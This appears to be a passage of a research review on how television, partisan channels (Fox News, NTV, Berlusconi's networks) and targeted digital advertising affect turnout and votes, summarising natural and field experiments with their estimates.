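Gentzkow estimated that by 1970 television had lowered off-year turnout outside the South by 5.6 points, half of the total fall since the 1950s. He put the presidential-year loss at 3.1 points, about a quarter of the fall. Other versions of his model put the off-year loss anywhere from 4.1 to 9.5 points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The timing also fits, since turnout in the counties that got television early began to drop relative to the others in 1946, and the gap mostly stopped growing once the others had television too.

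His explanation is that people switched from sources of political news to a medium with much better entertainment and very little news. Until 1963, the evening news on NBC and CBS lasted 15 minutes. In the 1950s, network radio had about seven times as much scheduled news as network television, but radio listening fell by almost half between 1950 and 1955. In a 1952 national survey, people in counties with television were about 11 points less likely to have read about the campaign in a newspaper, and 28 points less likely to have heard about it on the radio.

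People in television counties also knew less about local candidates. Among those who said they had voted in a House race, people in television counties were 34 percentage points less likely to be able to name a candidate. The gap was 24 points for the Senate. These figures are rough, because the survey covered a single year and the margin of error puts the House gap anywhere from about 13 to 55 points.

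The loss of local news would explain why turnout fell most in off-years. National television covered presidential candidates, but a station that served many congressional districts could not cover each race in much detail. Gentzkow found that television reduced off-year turnout more in areas where stations served many districts. However, the share of survey respondents who could name a House candidate did not vary measurably with the number of districts, so this part of the explanation is plausible but unproven.

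Strömberg had found that radio, unlike television, seems to have raised turnout in elections for governor. Gentzkow suggests that radio differed because people could read a newspaper while they listened, and because it carried more politics. A cheaper medium can therefore change elections without persuading anyone, because people may give up something else, such as newspapers, to use it.

Gentzkow measured turnout, not which candidates gained, so the fall he found is not direct evidence of a power shift. He mentions research by Markus Prior arguing that television in the 1950s increased the advantage of incumbents.

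### What an advert is worth

During the 1948 presidential campaign, Harry Truman travelled more than 30,000 miles and shook over half a million hands. Four years later, Dwight Eisenhower reached far more people at much lower cost with television adverts. In the 2015–2016 election cycle, American campaigns and their supporters spent over $2.75 billion to air more than 4.25 million television adverts.

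Campaigns advertise most where they think it will help, so places with more adverts also differ in other ways from places with fewer. *Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) avoids this problem by comparing neighbouring counties on either side of a border between media markets, which are groups of counties that receive the same local stations. Campaigns buy adverts for a whole market at once.

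Fayette and Shelby are adjacent rural counties in Illinois with about 22,000 people each. Fayette is in the St. Louis television market, which also covers part of Missouri, a closely fought state in 2008. In the last 60 days of that campaign, stations in the St. Louis market aired thousands of presidential adverts, while those in Shelby's market aired fewer than twenty.

Spenkuch and Toniatti compared pairs like this in the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012, and used audience ratings to estimate how many adverts the average adult saw. When people saw about 22 more adverts for one candidate than for the other, that candidate's margin rose by about half a percentage point. The total amount of advertising had almost no effect on turnout.

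The persuasion rate for all of a candidate's television adverts together was about 1.1% for Democrats and 0.4% for Republicans. The rates for a single advert were 0.03% and 0.01% respectively. Spenkuch and Toniatti calculate that a viewer would have to see about 500 adverts to equal the persuasive effect of Fox News, whose persuasion rate was about 11%. The average adult saw about 75 in the last 60 days of the 2008 campaign, split between the two sides.

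Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, applied the same method to more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018, including many for lower offices. They also compared all counties with advertising data, adjusting for each county's usual vote and for statewide trends. The table shows how much a candidate's share of the two-party vote rose for every 100 more adverts their side ran than the rival side in the last two months of the campaign. It also shows the average number of adverts each party ran in a county's media market.

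| Office | Gain, neighbouring counties | Gain, all counties | Average adverts, Democratic / Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 0.02 points | 0.03 points | 1,579 / 1,171 |
| Senate | 0.04 | 0.06 | 1,758 / 1,637 |
| Governor | 0.06 | 0.09 | 1,779 / 1,788 |
| House | 0.08 | 0.09 | 449 / 375 |
| State attorney general | 0.19 | 0.26 | 305 / 296 |
| State treasurer | 0.35 | 0.34 | 88 / 79 |

The presidential estimate closely matches Spenkuch and Toniatti's, since a half-point change in the margin is a quarter-point change in vote share. A swing from an extreme Republican advertising advantage to an extreme Democratic one would change the presidential vote share by only about half a point.

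An advert was 10 to 19 times as effective in a race for treasurer or attorney general as in a presidential one. Sides and colleagues estimate the cost per extra vote at about $365 for president, $200 for the Senate and $125 for governor. Spenkuch and Toniatti put it at $170 for the 2008 presidential race, about the same as for mail or professional phone calls.

These costs are high, but they can be worth paying in a close election. Sides and colleagues calculate that a $10 million advertising advantage in one state might have gained a presidential candidate 27,000 votes, about enough to change the result in Michigan, Wisconsin or New Hampshire in 2016.

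The two studies differ on why adverts work. Spenkuch and Toniatti studied the voting records of people who lived near market borders in 2008 and 2012. Registered Democrats were less likely to vote than registered Republicans, but the gap was almost two percentage points smaller on the side of the border where people saw about 20 more pro-Democratic adverts. If most people who turn out vote for their own party, the smaller gap could account for most of the effect on vote shares without any change in people's opinions.

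Sides and colleagues compared neighbouring counties from 2008 to 2018 and found no link between adverts and turnout. Adverts for one office also did not help the party's candidates for other offices, as we would expect if they had brought more of its supporters to the polls. The much larger effects in lower races are also evidence that adverts change minds, because a turnout effect should be about equally large for every office on the ballot. However, the study's turnout test combined adverts for all offices, which could hide an effect that only presidential adverts have.

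### How quickly the effect fades

The clearest evidence on how the effects of adverts fade comes from a field experiment in Texas. In January 2006, Governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let researchers randomise the start date and number of his television adverts in 18 media markets. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) measured the results with a telephone poll that ran throughout the campaign. The main advert showed Texan landscapes and ordinary citizens while Perry talked about his pride in the state.

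J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports in its summary *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads* that Perry's standing against his rivals was 4.73 points higher in weeks when the adverts aired. One week later the effect was −0.17 points, effectively zero. Radio adverts had no significant effect at any point.

J-PAL puts the cost of the television adverts in the Texas experiment at less than $5 per vote, about a twenty-fifth of what Sides and colleagues estimated for governors' races. But no vote was held the week the adverts ran, and the gains had disappeared before the primary in March. The costs probably differ because the effects of adverts fade and campaigns compete. Spenkuch and Toniatti note that average spending per media market in the presidential campaigns they studied was more than ten times what it was in the Texas experiment.

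*How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) estimated the rate of decay more precisely. In the 2000 presidential election, an advert lost half its effect in about four days, though a small part lasted at least six weeks. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, adverts had larger immediate effects but lost half of them within one or two days, and had no measurable long-run effect.

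They explain this by distinguishing two ways people form opinions. Most people, when asked about a candidate, rely on whatever they can remember, so an advert stops affecting them once they forget it. A smaller number adjust their view of the candidate each time they hear something new, so an advert can still affect their view after they have forgotten it.

An effect that fades within days can still matter if the campaign keeps advertising. Hill and colleagues found that about half of the advertising effect remaining on election day in 2000 came from the final week, and the rest from the five weeks before.

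Sides and colleagues found that summer adverts had no effect on election results, but that September adverts mattered about as much as October ones. This is hard to reconcile with an advert's effect having a half-life of a day or two. Campaigns that advertise heavily in September may also do so in October, which would make the effects of the two months hard to separate. Either way, the effect of an advert seems to last for weeks at most.

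### Near-zero averages and the exceptions

In 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck published 59 experiments from the 2016 presidential campaign, in which they showed real campaign adverts to a total of 34,000 people. Climate Advocacy Lab, an organisation that collects research for campaigners, reports that the adverts slightly changed how favourably people saw the candidates but had no significant effect on how they planned to vote. It made little difference whether the adverts were for a primary or a general election, or when people saw them. If no type of advert or viewer shows a much larger effect than the others, matching adverts to viewers cannot add much.

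The evidence on direct contact with voters is even more discouraging for campaigns. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments and found that the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. They then ran nine new experiments, which provided about ten times as much statistical evidence on personal contact as all the earlier ones, and again found an average effect of zero.

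HuffPost's *Traditional Campaign Tactics Are Basically A Waste Of Time, New Study Concludes* reports a best guess that television and online adverts, like the other tactics studied, have zero effect, though there was less evidence about adverts. The border comparisons suggest a small positive effect. These conclusions are closer than they look, because few field experiments could distinguish a gain of 0.02 points per 100 adverts from zero.

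In a general election, most voters already know which party they prefer, and both sides are trying to reach them. Persuasion works better when one of these conditions is missing:

- **Little-known candidates.** In surveys from 2006 to 2018, 47% of people could not say how liberal or conservative their House candidates were, compared with 15% for presidential candidates. Sides and colleagues found that extra adverts reduced this uncertainty much more in House and Senate races than in presidential ones.
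- **Primaries.** The candidates all belong to the same party, so party loyalty does not help voters choose between them. Bird and Peress (2025), in *Estimating the persuasive effects of advertising in presidential primary elections*, call presidential primaries "arguably" the most dynamic campaigns in American politics.
- **Ballot measures.** In these votes, citizens decide directly on a proposed law, and the ballot usually has no party label to guide them.

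Kalla and Broockman found that contact from campaigns could change votes in primaries and ballot measures, but that it persuaded voters in general elections only in two rare cases. Early contact changed opinions when researchers measured them immediately, but the change then faded. Contact also worked when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and a campaign worked hard to identify the voters who might switch.

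Working America, a canvassing organisation linked to trade unions, ran experiments early in the campaign to see which voters its conversations persuaded. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state it then won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than it would have by choosing voters from polls, experience and intuition. The same kinds of voters remained persuadable until election day. Finding these voters takes money and time, and there may not be many of them.

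### Why campaigns keep spending

Adverts can change many votes without much effect on the result, because the two sides' gains partly cancel out. In the last 60 days of the 2008 campaign, the average adult saw about 45 adverts for Barack Obama and 30 for John McCain. Spenkuch and Toniatti estimate that these adverts affected the decisions of about 2.2 million people. If Obama had advertised only as much as McCain, his winning margin of about 9.5 million votes would have shrunk by a little over half a million.

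This doesn't mean that either candidate could have safely stopped advertising, because nothing would then have offset the other side's adverts. Sides and colleagues also found little sign of diminishing returns, except at very high levels of advertising, so a campaign with money left over can usually still gain a few votes by spending it. The effects of adverts also fade, so a campaign has to keep spending to maintain them.

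Control of the government can also depend on a handful of close races. Before the 2022 midterm elections, when the Senate was split 50–50, campaigns were on course to spend $9.7 billion on advertising of all kinds, far more than in 2018 or 2020, according to HowStuffWorks' *Do Campaign TV Ads Really Change Voters' Minds?* (2022). Cousins, in *Do ads win votes?*, gives an estimate of $10 billion for the 2024 cycle, about 70% of it on television. The total for 2008 was $2.6 billion, though these figures may not all count the same things.

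Some of the spending may be wasteful. An expert interviewed in Nautilus' *Do Political Ads Influence Voting Behavior?* says that campaign consultants recommend adverts because they earn large commissions on them. The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work?* points out that no candidate will stop advertising to find out whether it works, so many campaign practices rest on habit and untested hunches.

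The need to match a rival's spending could affect who holds power even when the two sides' adverts cancel out. Little-known candidates gain the most from each advert but often have the least money for advertising, and some may decide not to run. Comparisons of neighbouring counties would miss this effect.

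## Television channels that favoured one side: the United States, Russia and Italy

A campaign has to pay for each television advert, but the owner of a channel can favour a party every day in programmes that people choose to watch, and advertisers or subscribers usually cover the cost. Economists have measured the political effects of three such owners: Rupert Murdoch, who started Fox News in the United States; Vladimir Gusinsky, who founded NTV in Russia; and Silvio Berlusconi, who built Italy's largest commercial network.

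### Fox News and the cable companies

Murdoch launched Fox News in October 1996 as a 24-hour news channel to the right of its main competitors. Cable systems had limited room, so Fox had to convince each company to carry it, often in place of another channel. One large company, TCI, signed early, and by November 2000 its successor offered Fox in 32.5% of the towns it served. Another, Adelphia, signed late and offered it in 7.5%. So neighbouring towns often differed in whether they had Fox, for reasons that had little to do with their politics.

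*The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) used these differences as a natural experiment covering 9,256 towns in 28 states. Fox had mostly gone to larger, more urban towns with big cable systems, so the paper adjusted for this and compared towns only with others in the same congressional district or county. On that basis, Fox raised the Republican vote by 0.4 to 0.7 points. In the unadjusted figures, the Republican presidential vote rose less between 1996 and 2000 in towns with Fox (5.9 points) than in the others (7.1 points).

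Before Fox arrived, the towns that got it were no more Republican than others in the same district or county, and were not moving in that direction. Towns that got Fox later, between 2000 and 2003, showed no extra Republican gain in 2000, as we would expect if the channel caused the difference. Republican Senate candidates also gained about 0.7 points, although Fox hardly mentioned most of them, which suggests that the channel moved viewers towards the party in general.

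The persuasion rate depends on who counts as a viewer. Having Fox on cable raised the share of residents who watched at least half an hour a week by 2.5 to 3.7 points. Dividing the extra Republican votes by these extra viewers gives a persuasion rate of 12% to 28%. This simple division works because the corrections for turnout and for people who already voted Republican almost cancel out. Nearly five times as many people said they had watched Fox at some point in the past week. DellaVigna and Kaplan had this wider measure for only part of their sample, so they scaled up the half-hour audience by the equivalent ratio for CNN, about 3.4. This lowers the rate to between 3% and 8%.

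The size of the effect on votes is also uncertain. An early draft of DellaVigna and Kaplan's study found no effect, but it gave villages the same weight as cities and included several hundred towns with unreliable data. *The Consequences of Broader Media Choice* (Hopkins and Ladd, 2014) found an average effect on voting intentions indistinguishable from zero, but a sizeable one among Republicans and independents who leaned to neither party. The two studies' results are compatible if Fox mainly brought out conservatives who might otherwise have stayed at home. DellaVigna and Kaplan did find that Fox raised turnout most in Democratic districts.

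Better data on cable systems later showed that nearly 40% of the towns DellaVigna and Kaplan had counted as lacking Fox actually had it. Errors like this usually make an effect look smaller than it is, but the corrected estimate was lower, at 0.26 to 0.36 points.

### Channel numbers and a growing effect

By 2002 almost every cable subscriber could get Fox, so researchers could no longer compare towns with and without it. In *Bias in Cable News*, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), who also made the correction, instead used Fox's channel number as an instrument. People looking for something to watch tend to start among the low numbers, where the popular channels are, so more of them stop at Fox if it is channel 25 than if it is channel 65. Cable companies often gave new channels the next free number, so Fox's number depended partly on when each company happened to add it.

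Where Fox News's channel number was one standard deviation lower, people watched it for about 2.5 more minutes a week, and the Republican vote share in 2008 was about 0.3 percentage points higher. The channel number did not predict how an area had voted in 1996. It also did not predict how much Fox News local satellite subscribers watched, who all had the same national line-up. The result is less certain when comparing only areas within the same county. MSNBC, which had begun to favour the Democrats around 2006, had no measurable effect.

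Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which people prefer channels close to their own views, and their views move towards those of the channels they watch. A viewer who moves to the right therefore enjoys Fox more and watches more of it. They used the model to estimate how much lower the Republican presidential vote would have been if cable television had not carried Fox:

| Election | Republican loss without Fox |
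|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.46 points |
| 2004 | 3.59 points |
| 2008 | 6.34 points |

The estimate grew because Fox gained viewers and moved further to the right. Yurukoglu said in an interview with the American Economic Association that the effects were larger than he and Martin had expected.

The later figures are much less certain than the 0.3-point estimate. Americans watched Fox for roughly an hour a week on average, so removing the channel would change viewing more than twenty times as much as the channel numbers did. The calculation assumes that the rest of that hour would have had a similar effect per minute. It also leaves out how politicians and other broadcasters would have reacted to a country without Fox.

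In the same model, Fox alone could have changed the 2008 vote by up to 16 points through its choice of slant, and a single owner of Fox, CNN and MSNBC could have changed it by up to 29. These estimates extrapolate even further, but it seems right that a single owner would have more influence, because viewers who disliked its slant would have had no other cable news to turn to.

### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

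Fox's regular viewers choose to watch it, so they might already be too committed for it to change their views. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, tested this with a randomised field experiment in September 2020. According to CJR (2022), the roughly 800 participants watched about 14 hours of Fox a week and hardly any CNN, and 92% of them were Republicans. The researchers offered more than 300 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, and quizzed them regularly to check that they had. These participants averaged nearly six hours of CNN a week, so each cost the researchers almost $90 a week.

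After a month, these viewers knew more about subjects that CNN had covered heavily and Fox had not, especially the pandemic, and considered those subjects more important. Some of their political attitudes became more moderate. They were also more likely to think that Fox would not report a mistake by President Trump. A channel can influence its viewers by covering some topics and leaving out others (Fortune, 2022), a practice that Broockman and Kalla call "partisan coverage filtering".

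When the payments ended, the viewers went back to Fox, and most of the changes faded. The other channel had influenced their opinions, but they did not want to keep watching it. PolitiFact quotes Broockman as saying that partisan media has power partly "because its consumers don't want to watch alternatives".

A complete switch away from Fox would probably have a larger effect than the experiment measured. Broockman and Kalla did not tell the paid viewers to stop watching Fox, and Truth or Fiction reports that some recorded it to watch later.

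### NTV in the 1999 Russian election

In the 1999 parliamentary election, NTV was the only national channel independent of the Russian government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. The two largest channels supported Unity, a party formed that autumn with the backing of the prime minister, Vladimir Putin. NTV criticised Unity and was more favourable to several opposition parties.

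*Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2009) compared places with and without a usable NTV signal. NTV had taken over transmitters built for a Soviet educational channel, so their locations had little to do with the politics of 1999. In the version published in 2011, NTV lowered Unity's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3, and reduced turnout by 3.8. In a survey, NTV viewers were more likely to vote for the opposition than non-viewers who had stated the same voting intention a month earlier.

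NTV's effect on Unity's vote was more than ten times the largest estimate for Fox in 2000. DellaVigna and Gentzkow's survey puts NTV's persuasion rate at only 7.7%, well within the usual range, so its viewers do not seem to have been unusually easy to persuade. But a larger share of the population watched NTV than Fox, and Russia's other main channels had all been giving viewers the opposite view, whereas Fox was one more news channel among several. Many Russian voters also had no long-standing loyalty to parties that were only months or years old.

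Enikolopov and colleagues found that NTV had less effect on people who knew more about politics or had other sources of political news. It had more effect on retired people, who watched much more television.

The government then took NTV from its owner, Gusinsky. NTV's parent company owed large debts to Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company. In June 2000, three months after Putin won the presidency, prosecutors had Gusinsky arrested. He agreed to sell his media companies to Gazprom, and the authorities dropped the charges and let him leave the country. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the state had used his detention to pressure him into the sale.

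In April 2001 Gazprom replaced NTV's management, and its guards took over the studios. Many of the journalists moved to a smaller channel, TV-6, which the authorities took off the air in January 2002. Viewers could still watch NTV, but Russia no longer had a large national channel that opposed the government.

### Berlusconi's entertainment channels

Italian law in the early 1980s allowed private television only at the local level. Berlusconi, a property developer, got round this by buying local stations and having them show the same programmes at the same time. In 1984 magistrates in three regions stopped the broadcasts. The prime minister, Bettino Craxi, a friend of Berlusconi, issued a decree that put them back on the air.

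The channels showed films, soap operas, cartoons and game shows, and had no national news programmes until 1991. Berlusconi did not enter politics until 1994. Any effect of the early broadcasts on votes for his party, Forza Italia, therefore cannot have come from political messages at the time.

*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) compared towns that could receive the channels before 1985 with towns that got them later in the decade. It relied on differences in reception caused by the terrain between each town and the transmitters, much as the studies of radio in Rwanda and of Father Coughlin had done. In 1994, Forza Italia's vote share was about one percentage point higher in the towns with better early reception. The gap persisted through five elections, up to 2008, long after the rest of the country had the same channels.

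The effect came mainly from people who were very young or fairly old when the channels arrived, the two groups that watched the most television. Durante and colleagues found that people who grew up with the channels scored lower on literacy and numeracy tests as adults and were less involved in civic life. They argue that this made these viewers more receptive to Berlusconi's simple, populist language. Watching television may have replaced reading, homework or meeting other people.

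In 2013 early access to Berlusconi's channels also helped the Five Star Movement, a populist party they did not support. This result fits the explanation better than it fits loyalty to Berlusconi.

The link to skills is harder to establish than the effect on votes, because differences in local schools could also affect test scores. The link also doesn't explain the effect on older viewers, who had finished school decades earlier. They may have grown used to the channels and kept watching when these began to carry news that favoured Berlusconi.

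### Habitual viewing and brief adverts

A minute of Fox News was probably no more persuasive than a minute of campaign advertising. In Spenkuch and Toniatti's study, about 11 extra minutes of adverts raised a candidate's vote share by a quarter of a point. A lower channel number for Fox added 2.5 minutes of viewing a week, or more than two hours a year, and raised the Republican share by about 0.3 points. The comparison is rough, because much of Fox's programming is not about elections and adverts run when voters are about to decide.

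A channel has an advantage over campaign adverts because people watch it for far longer than any campaign could afford to buy. In the last 60 days of the 2008 campaign, the average adult saw less than 40 minutes of presidential adverts in total. The Fox viewers in Broockman and Kalla's experiment watched about 120 hours of the channel over 60 days.

Repetition also makes decay less important, because a daily programme renews its effect before it fades, whereas an advert loses most of its effect within days. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that the Republican gain from Fox was at least as large in 2004 as in 2000. Most viewers could still watch Fox in 2004, so this does not show that they remembered what they had seen four years earlier. When people were paid to watch CNN for a month, its influence on them later faded, which suggests that much of the effect depends on people continuing to watch.

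Berlusconi's channels are an exception, since the gap between towns lasted after the towns had equal access to television. A lasting change in what children learned could explain this, because the gap would have closed if the effect came from persuasion that fades unless it is repeated.

Choice also limits habitual media because audiences can become more one-sided over time. In 2000, 37.5% of people who had watched Fox in the past week were Republicans and 29.4% were Democrats, so the channel still had many Democrats to win over. The regular Fox viewers in the 2020 experiment were almost all Republicans, though Broockman and Kalla had selected people who watched little CNN. A channel with that audience can still affect turnout and what its viewers care about, but it has few people left to convert.

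### When a channel decided who governed

Fox may have decided the presidential election of 2000. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox gained him about 10,800 votes in the state, and the lowest corrected estimate still implies about 5,000. But Fox could have decided the election only because Florida was almost tied and its result settled the national one. Yurukoglu notes that in a close election "anything could flip" the result.

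Taken literally, the 2004 figure means that Bush, who won 50.7% of the vote, would have lost without Fox. This is possible, but the conclusion depends on the model's extrapolation. Fox's estimated effect was largest in 2008, when the Republican, John McCain, lost by seven points.

NTV had the largest measured effect of the three but did not change who governed Russia. If its effect was similar everywhere it could be received, it lowered Unity's national vote share by six or seven points. Unity finished about one point behind the Communists, so NTV probably kept it out of first place. But Putin already held office by appointment. Boris Yeltsin made him acting president on the last day of 1999, and Putin won the presidential election the following March with 53% of the vote, while NTV was still independent.

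Berlusconi became prime minister in 1994 and twice more. His party, Forza Italia, won 21% of the vote in 1994, but early access to his channels accounts for only about one percentage point of its share in areas with good reception. He also needed alliances with other right-wing parties in the north and south, and the collapse of the parties that had governed Italy since the war, after prosecutors uncovered widespread corruption.

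However, comparing towns does not measure the advantages that television gave Berlusconi everywhere. By 1994 his channels reached almost every Italian household and ran his campaign's adverts, and staff from his advertising company helped to set up the party. These advantages were not always enough, and his coalition lost the 2006 election by about 25,000 votes out of 38 million.

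## Targeted digital advertising and unpaid posts on social media

Paid adverts on social media made it much cheaper to choose who sees a message, and unpaid posts removed most of the entry cost. Starting a television channel is expensive and usually requires a licence, whereas a candidate for a town council can buy a Facebook advert for a few dollars, and anyone with a phone can post for nothing. The unpaid posts seem to have had larger political effects than the adverts, although public worry has centred on the adverts.

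### How a campaign buys a targeted advert

An American campaign usually starts with the voter file, a list of registered voters that shows which elections each person voted in. Data firms add estimates of how likely each person is to vote and to support a given candidate. The campaign picks the people it wants to reach and uploads their details to Facebook, which looks for matching accounts. The campaign can also target people who have visited its website, or a "lookalike audience" of users who resemble the people on its list. When one of these people opens Facebook, an automatic auction decides which adverts appear.

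Harukawa (2021) separates tailoring, which means writing a message to suit a particular audience, from targeting, which means delivering it only to that audience. Social media mainly cut the cost of targeting. A candidate for the Illinois legislature who advertises on St. Louis television pays to reach many people in Missouri, who cannot vote in Illinois. On Facebook, the same candidate can pay to reach registered voters in one district.

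The cost per exposure did not clearly fall. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) gives an average price of $25.10 per thousand impressions (single showings to one person) for adverts about the 2020 presidential campaign. That is about half what campaign practitioners reported paying for YouTube adverts in 2024, but a person can scroll past a Facebook advert in under a second.

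Campaigns moved their money quickly. Digital adverts took 2–3% of American political advertising spending in 2016 and 18%, or $1.6 billion, in 2020.

### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica was a British-run consultancy that worked for Ted Cruz and then Donald Trump in the 2016 presidential election. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, said it had a model that predicted the personality of every adult in the United States, which campaigns could use to send each type of person a different advert. Some of the data came from a Facebook personality quiz that about 270,000 people installed. Facebook's rules at the time also let the quiz collect data about their friends, so it may have gathered data from as many as 87 million accounts.

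When newspapers reported this in March 2018, many of those alarmed by it assumed that the method worked. Brad Parscale, who ran Trump's digital campaign, had already credited Facebook adverts with the victory. In 2019 Jack Dorsey, then the head of Twitter, banned political adverts on the platform and warned that internet advertising could "influence votes to affect the lives of millions". By 2020 more than three-quarters of Americans objected to social media companies using people's data to target political adverts.

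The UK Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, investigated the firm and seized its servers. She reported to Parliament in October 2020 that it had mostly used well-known statistical methods and widely available software, and bought much of its data from commercial suppliers. Some of its staff doubted the accuracy of its models and worried that its sales claims were exaggerated. She found no significant role for the firm in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Facebook paid a £500,000 fine in Britain and $5 billion in an American settlement over its wider handling of privacy.

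Denham's inquiry was about data protection, so it could not show whether the firm's adverts had changed any votes. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports four later studies in which adverts matched to people's personalities consistently did better, but it describes the effects as "rather small". Its simulation predicts that for every 100,000 people who see a well-matched advert instead of a typically matched one, about 2,500 more would find it persuasive. This figure measures how people rate the advert, and many people who rate an advert as persuasive do not change their vote.

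### Three trials in American elections

In *Does digital advertising affect vote choice?* (2022), Coppock, Green and Porter measured the effect of digital adverts on real votes. Shortly before the 2018 midterm elections, a Democratic-leaning campaign group let them randomly choose which of 210 ZIP codes (postal areas) in Florida would get its adverts. In 106 of them, Facebook and Instagram users saw one of two videos that attacked the Republicans over gun control. The group spent $30,000 showing each video. Viewers watched for at least three seconds more than 1.1 million times, but to the end only about 118,000 times.

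Ballots are secret, so the researchers compared vote totals in 853 precincts, adjusting for how each had voted in the three previous elections. The Democratic share was 0.04 percentage points lower where the adverts ran, with a margin of error that ran from a loss of about 1.7 points to a gain of about 1.6. The article also gives an unadjusted gain of 2.1 points, but this is a misprint for 0.2, according to *Errata on Coppock, Green and Porter (2022)*.

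Coppock and colleagues then combined their result with three earlier trials and got an average gain of 0.7 points, with a standard deviation of 0.4. From this they calculated a cost of $8.68 per vote, compared with the $125 or more that Sides and colleagues estimated for television adverts in major statewide races. The digital figure is probably much too low, because it implies that about 5,800 people in the targeted areas switched sides, or one for every 20 complete video views. A single television advert persuades at most about three people in 10,000.

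Campaign professionals often object that such trials are too small to detect anything, and one pollster compared them to testing whether a single potato chip affects people's health. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested a much bigger dose. Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million over eight months in 2020 on online adverts against Trump and for Joe Biden in five closely fought states. It targeted people who might or might not vote and whom its models placed in the political middle. Before the campaign started, it randomly chose a group who would not see its adverts.

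The trial compared 1.7 million targeted voters with a control group of 288,000 that Acronym had set aside. Facebook matched about 60% of the people on the list, and they saw an average of 754 adverts each, at $4.46 per person. Turnout in the two groups differed by 0.06 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

The adverts may have had opposite effects on the two sides. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The difference between these effects was barely statistically significant. Aggarwal and colleagues had planned to compare registered Democrats with registered Republicans but lacked party registration for 72% of the voters. They switched to the modelled scores after seeing data on early voting, though before seeing the final turnout.

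Even if these gains were real, they were expensive. Acronym spent about $2.70 for each person on its list, including those whom Facebook could not match, so a 0.4-point increase cost roughly $670 for each additional Biden-leaning voter. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the $150,000 Russia spent on Facebook adverts in 2016 could not plausibly have changed turnout enough to affect the result. They had no data on which candidate people chose, so the trial would have missed anyone who voted anyway but switched candidates.

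Allcott and colleagues did the opposite and removed adverts. Meta worked with academics who had the final say over the analysis. For the last six weeks before the 2020 election, Meta replaced all political adverts in some volunteers' feeds with ordinary ones. For another group on Facebook, it removed only the adverts that advertisers had targeted with their own data. The experiment covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users.

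Facebook users whose feeds were left unchanged saw an average of 23 political adverts a week, nearly three times as many as the average American saw on television in recent presidential campaigns. Removing political adverts from other users' feeds had no detectable effect on their knowledge, polarisation, trust in the election, donations, turnout or opinions of the candidates. Removing only the targeted adverts made no clear difference either.

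One reason for this may be that few of the adverts tried to change anyone's mind. Allcott and colleagues found that 46% of the presidential adverts people saw on Facebook asked for donations, and only 26% aimed to persuade. Democrats and Republicans mostly saw their own party's adverts, and undecided voters saw fewer political adverts than people who had made up their minds. Cambridge Analytica had promoted a very different picture, in which campaigns sought out wavering voters and exploited their weaknesses.

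The adverts in the experiment may still have had a small effect on votes. Among people who saw all the adverts, their own party's candidate gained about 2 net votes per 100 people compared with those who saw none, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 0.2 to a gain of 4.2. The average user had seen $1.39 more advertising from their own side than from the other, so the central estimate is about $70 per net vote, compared with about $170 on television. Campaigns could therefore have good reason to buy the adverts even if the effect were too small to see in the national result.

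The volunteers may not have been typical, since Meta invited 14.6 million Facebook users to get its sample. Adverts might also have a larger effect earlier in a campaign or in a less polarised contest.

Allcott and colleagues converted their result and those of earlier experiments into net votes per thousand impressions. Researchers usually treat an estimate as different from zero only if it is at least about twice its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty.

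| Election | Net votes per 1,000 impressions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| US president, 2020 (broad definition of presidential adverts) | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| US president, 2020 (narrow definition) | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| US state legislature, 2012 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Texas Republican primary for lieutenant governor, 2014 | 0.70 | 1.28 |
| Berlin state election, 2016 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| US House, Florida, 2018 | −0.38 | 7.96 |
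| Mexican municipal elections, 2018 | 23.09 | 14.21 |

None of the estimates passes that test on its own. Five of the seven lie between 0.3 and 1, which would mean that a campaign needs 1,000 to 3,000 impressions to gain one vote.

Adverts do not seem to work better when they ask people to do something easier. Registering to vote online often takes under five minutes, but *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) found that the adverts had no effect on registration in three randomised trials. *How Ads Suppress Voter Turnout*, in the magazine *On Wisconsin*, reports that people who saw Facebook adverts discouraging voting were 1.9% less likely to vote than people who did not see them. But the advertisers chose whom to target, and some of those people might not have voted anyway.

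### How much targeting adds

The trials measured whole campaigns, so they cannot separate the effect of targeting from the effect of the adverts. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) separated the two effects in survey experiments, using video adverts about two proposals, an immigration bill and a universal basic income. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes the experiments.

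More than 23,000 people each watched one advert, or none, and gave their opinion of the policy. The researchers used the results to train a model that predicted which advert would work best on each kind of person. They then randomly assigned over 5,000 new people to see the advert that had worked best overall, an advert picked at random, the advert the model chose for them, or, as a control, no advert.

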